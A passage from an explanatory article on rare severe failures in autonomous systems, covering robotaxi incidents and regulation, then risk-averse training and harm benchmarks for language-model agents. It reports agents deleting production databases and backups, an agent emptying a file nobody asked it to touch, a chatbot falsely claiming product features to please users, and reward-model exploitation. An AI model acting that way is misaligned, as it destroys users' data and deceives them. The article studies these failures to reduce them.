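Freeways are missing as well, and Waymo has had trouble there. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its robotaxis from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones in separate incidents and that another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. The DMV called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety." Days later Waymo issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and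 one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. An earlier recall, described in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, followed cases of cars driving past ramp-closure signs.

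None of this changes the injury figures, because nobody was hurt and the comparison excludes those roads. A regulator looking only at crash rates would have had no reason to act.

### The Cruise dragging case

Three of the best-documented failures involve features that engineers had added to make the cars safer or more considerate. One ended Cruise's driverless service.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over to avoid blocking traffic, as its software required after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to review the crash, found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the car's side.

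Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision but dangerous when someone is under the car, and the software failed to tell these situations apart. Catching this error in a simulator would have required a scene in which another vehicle throws someone under the car, and the test would have had to continue after the impact to detect the dragging.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash. Cruise estimated in its recall report that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had driven only about 5 million driverless miles by then. At those rates, a fleet has a 61% to 95% chance of driving 5 million miles without such an event, so a clean record up to that October would have provided almost no reassurance. Over Waymo's present mileage,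 the same fault would be expected to cause 3 to 27 events.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly on the grounds that the company had withheld the footage of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024. The theoretical case for controlling the chance of *any* severe failure relies on the first one having consequences far beyond its direct harm, as the crash did for Cruise.

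### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. Waymo's cars had one rule for this and another against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of how the two rules came into conflict.

Both rules had worked together until Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users intend. With the new version, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, the software sometimes determined that a car that had stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way. The car then drove past the bus to clear the road, while children might still be crossing.

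1. On September 22, a car slowed for a bus and then passed it, the first known case.
2. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause.
3. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated every affected car so that staying still for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way.
4. In December, it formally recalled the software, which had run on 3,067 vehicles.

Police had issued 12 citations for this fault, and no car had hit anyone. Waymo's tests before release had missed the problem. The prediction software had changed, but the failure appeared in a courtesy rule that nobody had edited, so a test of only the changed part could easily have passed.

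The violations continued after the update. According to The Robot Report, Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes during the school year, including five after Waymo had assured it of a fix. In one of the 19, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a later case with a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car would have done better to keep waiting than to rely on human oversight, the usual remedy when an agent is uncertain.

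Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, and Waymo's cars might pass school buses less often than human drivers do on average. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses before it decided on a recall. Regulators still have good reason to treat a Waymo car's violation differently from a human driver's, because thousands of cars share the same software fault.

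In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents had come after the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). Both can be true, since Waymo may have fixed the remaining causes one at a time over the winter. But the number of citations also depends on how many buses carry cameras and how often police follow up.

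### When every car stops

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm before they cross. Waymo later said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the answers came late, and cars waiting at intersections added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

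Stopping to ask for help is an easy precaution for a single car, but it can fail for a fleet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars share ten assistants and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can handle 1,200 questions an hour. If each car asks once per hour of driving, at most 1,000 questions arrive in an hour and the waits are short. In a blackout, each car needs an answer after every 15 minutes of driving. The assistants can still answer only 1,200 questions an hour, so each car gets one answer every 50 minutes on average. It drives for 15 of those minutes and waits for the other 35, which means about 700 cars are stopped in the road at any moment.

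Testing one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal this, however many times engineers repeated the test. They would have to simulate the whole fleet, its assistants and the city's traffic during the same blackout. Waymo said that the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment, when caution had few drawbacks, and that it would adapt the rule to the fleet's present size. It also began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

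The fix gives up some caution at each intersection to avoid blocking traffic across the city. That may well be right, but a risk measure applied to a single car's trip would favor the opposite choice, because each car's record for the evening contains nothing worse than a long wait, while crossing without confirmation carries a small risk of a crash. A more cautious α would make the car stop more readily. The serious harm, such as an ambulance that can't get through, comes from many cars stopping together. To include it, designers would have to define an episode as an hour of a whole city's traffic and apply the risk measure to the total cost. Contrary to the pooling objection, running more cars doesn't average out such losses, because the same blackout stops all of them.

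### Cooling plants and balloons

A few deployed systems are known to have learned their control policies, and they handle rare failures differently. In 2018 Google DeepMind described a system that controlled cooling in several of Google's data centers. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the best setting within the operators' safety limits. It cut cooling energy by about 30% on average.

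The learned part of the system had several safeguards. The system discarded settings whose effects it could not predict confidently. The data center's own control system then checked each remaining choice against a separate set of limits. If something went wrong, control returned automatically to the ordinary rules, and operators could take over at any time.

In 2022, Jerry Luo, Cosmin Paduraru and co-authors described a controller for commercial buildings that explicitly used reinforcement learning. In live trials at two sites, it used about 9% and 13% less energy than the existing rule-based controller. These smaller figures are probably a better guide to the savings possible in an ordinary building, since few buildings have as many sensors as a Google data center.

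Loon, an Alphabet company, used reinforcement learning to keep high-altitude balloons near a chosen point so they could provide internet access. The balloons had no engines, so every few minutes the agent chose whether the balloon should rise, sink or stay level to catch a wind in a useful direction. Marc Bellemare, Salvatore Candido and co-authors trained the agent in a simulator that added random variation to historical winds, because forecasts are often wrong at those heights. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, published in 2020, the learned controller kept balloons within 50 kilometers of their target 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's earlier controller.

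The balloon agent had a distributional critic but picked actions using the critic's mean, so it was risk-neutral. Separate safety rules could block commands that would strain the balloon's envelope, drain its batteries or bring it too low.

These trials were too short to show how often the systems fail badly, so the reason to trust them lies mostly outside the learned policy. A building warms slowly, so there is time for a second controller to notice a bad setting and reverse it, and engineers know that the old controller is safe because it ran the building for years. (The layers can still fail together, for example if all of them read the same broken thermometer.)

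A self-driving car has much less time to react than a cooling plant, and no single action is safe in every situation. Cars have dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, driven past a school bus to clear the road, and blocked intersections when they stopped to ask for guidance. Engineers can copy the cooling plant's separate limits and human override, but they also have to work out when each fallback is dangerous.

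### What driving regulators require

The United States has no federal test that a driving system must pass before it goes on the road. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mainly concern equipment. *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis* (Hawkins, 2026), for example, describes a proposal to drop the requirement for a physical brake pedal. After launch, operators must report crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate defects and require recalls. Since June 2025, they no longer have to report the most trivial contacts. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to collect mileage by month and location as well, because without it nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports.

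Waymo uses its own criteria to decide whether a new version is ready, so the company that wants to launch also sets the threshold for launching. It presents its evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and commissions independent reviews of the process. A safety case can include evidence that mileage cannot provide, such as how the brakes behave when a part fails.

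California requires permits for testing and for commercial service, and it can suspend or restrict them quickly, as it did with Cruise and with Waymo's freeway driving. Draft rules that the DMV published in April 2025 called for a safety case and at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars. That distance provides little statistical evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash are compatible with a rate as high as 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 40 times the human rate in the independent study. The mileage requirement can expose a system that is plainly not ready, but the safety case has to provide the remaining evidence.

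Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers," a higher standard than the average driver. This excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison, but regulators still have to find out how often careful drivers crash, and police statistics don't separate them from other drivers. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

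The European Union's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems come closest to setting a numerical safety limit. They suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although a manufacturer may justify a different measure. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this is one death per 250 million miles, and showing that a system meets the limit by driving alone would take 750 million miles without a death. The rules also require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and reports on incidents in service.

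None of these rules limits CVaR or any other measure of the worst outcomes. The European figure limits an average rate, regardless of how deaths cluster. A fleet that kills one person every 10 million hours meets it exactly, and so does a fleet with a shared fault that kills ten people in one evening every 100 million hours.

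## Experiments on language-model agents

Companies now let language models run commands, edit files and change customer accounts, so a bad output can do damage before anyone reads it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, along with data on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A single call to the cloud provider erased both the database and its backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

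Reinforcement learning shapes how such agents behave. The state is the text so far, including the output of any tools, an action is the next piece of text or command, and an episode is one attempt at a task. A common training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and gives attempt i the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

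where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. GRPO aims for a high mean reward, so it is risk-neutral.

The first risk-averse methods for language models dealt with text. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Sapana Chaudhary and co-authors that trains for CVaR to suppress rare toxic replies. The paper adds a risk level that operators can change without retraining. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual limit on average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. If one distribution is no more likely than another to exceed any threshold, it dominates the other, and its CVaR is no higher at any level. An agent's command to delete a database table takes effect immediately,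 while a toxic reply does little until someone reads it.

### Tail-Aware Post-training

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, study harmless requests with a hidden hazard. In one of their tasks, a user asks an agent to retire three old price tables. Usually nothing depends on the tables, and the agent can drop them all in one call. But in 10% of episodes, the tables hold the only copy of 1,126 prices. The agent can discover this by running a check, but each check slightly reduces its reward, so skipping the check earns more reward on average.

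Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP) replaces the mean reward with entropic risk. It weights each attempt in proportion to exp(βr), where r is the attempt's reward and β is negative. Suppose four attempts have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −1, and β = −2. The exponentials are 0.135 for each good attempt and 7.39 for the bad one, so the bad attempt gets 7.39/7.80, or about 95% of the weight, compared with 25% in an average.

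When applied directly, this weighting has less effect as training proceeds. As the model settles on one way of doing a task, its attempts become more alike and their rewards move closer together. If the four rewards shrink to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, the bad attempt's share falls to 33%, and training is close to risk-neutral again. Dong and colleagues show that the strength of the weighting depends on β times the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the level of caution can change during training even if β is fixed.

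Their correction is to standardize the rewards within each group before weighting them:

1. The model attempts the same task G times (32 in the experiments).
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives z_i.
3. Each attempt gets a weight w_i proportional to exp(βz_i), with β = −2.
4. Its score is 1 − Gw_i, which takes the place of A_i in GRPO.

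The bad attempt now gets 97% of the weight in both versions of the example. This can reverse what the agent learns. For example, in a group of eight attempts, the agent might act directly and succeed in six, check first in one, and act directly and cause a disaster in the other.

| | Reward | GRPO score | TAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, succeeds (six attempts) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Checks first | 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
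| Direct, causes a disaster | −1 | −2.62 | −6.85 |

Under GRPO, the seven direct attempts average just above zero, and the check scores slightly below zero. Under TAP, the direct attempts average −0.14 and the check scores 0.96, so the agent learns to check.

The example needs at least three levels of reward. If a task has only two outcomes, pass and fail, a higher success rate improves both the mean and the entropic risk, so the two measures always rank policies in the same order.

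### Harm before and after training

Dong and colleagues built a benchmark, SafeTask, with 1,295 simulated tasks from 64 kinds of business. They also adapted CAPE-Bench, where a hidden fact, such as who owns a file, determines whether the agent may act. They trained three small open models and counted how often each caused harm when the hazard was present. "GRPO with a limit" adds a constraint on the harm rate and enforces it with a multiplier.

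| Harm when the hazard is present | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with a limit | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 66.5% |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 81.6% |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 56.9% |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 86.1% | 71.5% | 27.9% |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6% | 98.6% | 67.6% | 25.4% |

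GRPO made every model more dangerous than before training, while TAP made every model safer. Agents trained with TAP are still far from safe on SafeTask. The hazard is present in about 12% of episodes, so they cause harm in roughly 7–10% of all episodes. For OLMo, telling the untrained model to be careful worked slightly better (80.0%) than TAP, although Dong and colleagues state that TAP always does better than the instruction.

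The agents remained useful, completing 94–99% of hazard-free episodes on SafeTask, within five points of GRPO. The largest loss was on CAPE-Bench, where OLMo completed 75% with TAP and 85% with GRPO. Instruction following hardly changed. However, Gemma became worse at recognizing when none of its tools applied, which is worrying because the agent is supposed to act less rashly. Its accuracy fell from 51% to 38% on one test and from 57% to 42% on another.

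In a third test, τ-bench, a customer sometimes withdraws a request when the agent asks for confirmation. Qwen made the unwanted change in 51% of such cases before training, 55% after GRPO and 3% after TAP. It also completed more tasks with TAP, though only 20%.

Most of these figures come from a single training run. Dong and colleagues also selected tasks that favor their comparison, keeping a SafeTask task only if acting directly had the higher mean reward and checking had clearly better worst outcomes. Except with OLMo, they also told the agent in the request to use as few tool calls as possible. The experiment therefore shows what each objective does when raising the mean reward conflicts with improving the worst outcomes, but it can't show how often this happens in real work.

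These results leave open whether designers could solve the problem by raising the penalty for harm. Multiplying the penalties by eight barely helped GRPO, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which grows along with the penalty. However large the penalty, one bad attempt in a group of 32 can't score below −√31, or about −5.6. The eightfold penalty has a larger effect on the mean reward. With a typical hazard rate of 10% and a harm penalty of 0.7, it lowers the mean reward for acting directly by about 0.49, which exceeds the original advantage of at most 0.30 over checking. A fair test would raise the penalty in a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

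TAP's standardization could cause trouble with rarer hazards. If a hazard appears once in 1,000 episodes, 97% of groups of 32 contain no example of it. In those groups, the attempts that checked for the hazard get lower rewards than those that didn't, and TAP discourages the lowest-reward attempts most strongly. Nearly every group would therefore train the agent not to check.

An agent can also be too cautious. Dong and colleagues had TAP choose among American stocks, one-month Treasury bills and cash, using annual returns from 1927 to 2025. It chose Treasury bills 99.8% of the time, which cut the expected return from 12.2% to 3.3% a year. Someone saving for a retirement 30 years away would probably not choose this policy. Dong and colleagues describe β as the user's aversion to risk, but they set it to −2 for everyone and did not measure any user's preferences.

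### Forecasting the worst case

An operator also needs to know how bad the remaining failures will be, but the rarest will probably not appear in tests. In 2025, Erik Jones and co-authors proposed estimating these failures from near misses. Their method finds the probability p that each test prompt produces a given bad output and converts it to a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores often rise along a straight line as prompts become rarer, so the operator can extend the line to prompts too rare to appear in tests. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a score of −3, and each further factor of 100 in rarity adds 1. Then one prompt in 100 has at least about a 2-in-a-billion chance of producing the bad output, one in 10,000 has at least a 0.06% chance, and one in a million has at least a 7% chance. Like extreme value theory, to which it is related, the method fails when deployment includes a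 kind of prompt that the test lacked.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment. They use the scores in the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

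Making a model's tail risk predictable does not necessarily make it small. A model that reliably gives dangerous answers to one prompt in 1,000 is easy to forecast, and training for forecast accuracy alone can produce such a model. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore uses only the adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score. An accurate forecast still lets the operator decide against deployment, limit the number of uses or add other safeguards. An operator with a misleading forecast lacks that warning, even if the model's tail risk is smaller.

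In the password experiment, the main method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error about an eighth as large. It also made the worst leaks far less likely. In a simulated grid with rare traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for higher return did just as well.

The results on real user prompts are more modest. Before training, the forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, the worst of 2,050 prompts was about 60 times as likely to trigger an offensive first word as a forecast from 250 other toxic prompts had predicted. After a gentler version of the training, the forecast was within a factor of two. Schwarzer and Niekum chose this example because its original error was large. Over all 40 test sets, the total squared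 error fell by a factor of 3.2, and seven sets did not improve.

Training a model to pass a safety test can also make the test unreliable. The score covers only the first word of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before. But they tested the models only on the kinds of prompts used in training. The training set has to include the rare kinds of prompts, so the method offers no protection against an attack that nobody has thought of.

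### Human feedback as a source of risk

For many tasks, no program can calculate the reward, so people compare pairs of responses and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. Averaging these comparisons can hide the harm a response does to some people. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) argues that averaging fits a model to a "fictitious average human" and proposes training on the whole distribution of preferences.

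In *RA-PbRL*, Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) laid some of the theoretical groundwork. They proved that an agent can learn without ever seeing a reward, using only which of two complete episodes someone preferred. Its total regret over K episodes grows no faster than about √K, for both static and nested risk. For nested risk, the bound also grows as the rarest reachable state becomes rarer. If some policy reaches a state in only one of 10,000 episodes, part of the bound is 100 times as large as it would be if every state were certain to occur. They also proved that this kind of dependence is unavoidable in some tasks.

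The experiments used a task with four states and a simulated running robot. The preferences for the robot came from its recorded reward rather than from people. The agent had lower regret than earlier methods, but these tests provide little evidence about language models or how people judge harm.

People also make mistakes, and some may lie. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let an adversary reverse up to C of the K comparisons. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, their bound on regret for CVaR is proportional to

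$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{C}{\alpha}.$$

The first term comes from ordinary uncertainty and the second from the reversed labels. Moving from the mean to α = 0.01 multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 100. CVaR can give an episode up to 1/α times its normal weight, so a reversed label on a rare disaster can matter far more than it would for the mean. This is an upper bound, so some reversed labels may do less damage.

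Ni and Lai limit the damage by giving less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood outcomes. They tested this on a simulated two-step problem with α = 0.2, 6,000 episodes and 20 reversed labels. When the agent knew the transition probabilities, total regret was about 2,600–2,700, compared with 5,400–5,500 for the same method with equal weights. A version that ignored the possibility of false labels sometimes had even lower regret, but its error margins became invalid as false labels increased. The experiment did not involve human judges or a language model.

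Reward models can also err without bad labels. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors have a heavy tail, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the original model, even with the usual penalty for drifting away from that model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails. CVaR and TAP would not help, since they concentrate on attempts with low scores, and responses that exploit these errors have high scores.

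### Rewarding rare successes

Some tasks call for the opposite attitude to risk. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to produce rare excellent answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, their method, TailRL, maximizes

$$\int_0^1 \log P(R > x)\, dx,$$

the average log-probability of exceeding a randomly chosen threshold x. The logarithm gives the most weight to thresholds that the model seldom reaches.

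In practice, the attempts that exceed a threshold split the credit for it equally. Suppose four attempts have rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1. All four split the credit for thresholds below 0.2, which gives them 0.05 each. The best attempt also gets all 0.8 of the credit above that, so it has 85% of the total credit, compared with 63% of the summed rewards.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a small language model to make slow programs faster. The reward was the speedup if the new program passed every test and zero otherwise. With two standard methods, including GRPO, the model learned to copy the original program, which reliably gave a reward of about 1. With TailRL, it made riskier changes. Its programs were correct less often, but the best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, compared with about as fast as the original for the standard methods.

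TailRL's mean reward was also higher, at 2.92, so copying was a poor policy even for a risk-neutral agent. The standard methods had stopped producing the rare successes they needed to learn from. Blindness to success causes a similar problem in CVaR training. In a text maze where the starting policy found the shortest path only once in 10,000 attempts, TailRL learned but standard methods failed. In a task of clicking the right part of a screen, TailRL's first attempt was about as accurate as one standard method's, but TailRL needed only four or eight attempts to match what that method achieved with 1,024.

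This approach makes sense when a program can check the answers and a failed attempt uses up only computing time. For example, a compiler and a set of tests can reject 1,023 bad programs and keep the good one. But rejecting an attempt does not undo a deletion it has already made. If each attempt had a 1% chance of destroying a live database, 1,024 attempts would almost certainly destroy it. A company could reasonably use TailRL to search for a faster program in an isolated copy of its system, and a more cautious agent to install the result.

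### Harm outside the score

Both approaches depend on a score that reflects the harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei et al., 2026) tested coding agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 150 ordinary requests, checking separately for success and damage. In one example, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can safely be run twice. An agent avoids adding the text a second time by emptying the source file, which nobody asked it to do. On average, the agents completed 95% of tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm that the benchmark checked for. Chen and colleagues had revised the tasks until weaker agents caused harm, so these figures don't show how often agents cause harm in normal use.

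If the score came only from the success test, the agent that emptied the file would get full marks, so its attempt would not be in the tail at any α or β. A check for one kind of damage helps only if the damage takes the expected form. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) points out that a check on one destination can miss harm that takes another route, and proposes a judge that inspects both the agent's own record and the changed files and accounts.

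Human ratings miss harm that appears after the rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot on users' immediate reactions in simulated shopping conversations. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell, partly because the chatbot falsely claimed that products had the features users wanted. Showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they gave their rating largely corrected this, but only for outcomes the simulation included.

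SafeTask depends on its simulator in the same way. Its designers rejected many draft tasks because someone could have undone the supposed catastrophe, so in the remaining tasks a deletion is meant to be permanent. A company's own simulator might instead let backups survive when an agent deletes a database, whereas at PocketOS the call that deleted the database also erased the backups. If the simulated backups survive, the only loss is the time needed to restore the data, and even a very cautious agent could learn to treat deletion as a minor mistake.
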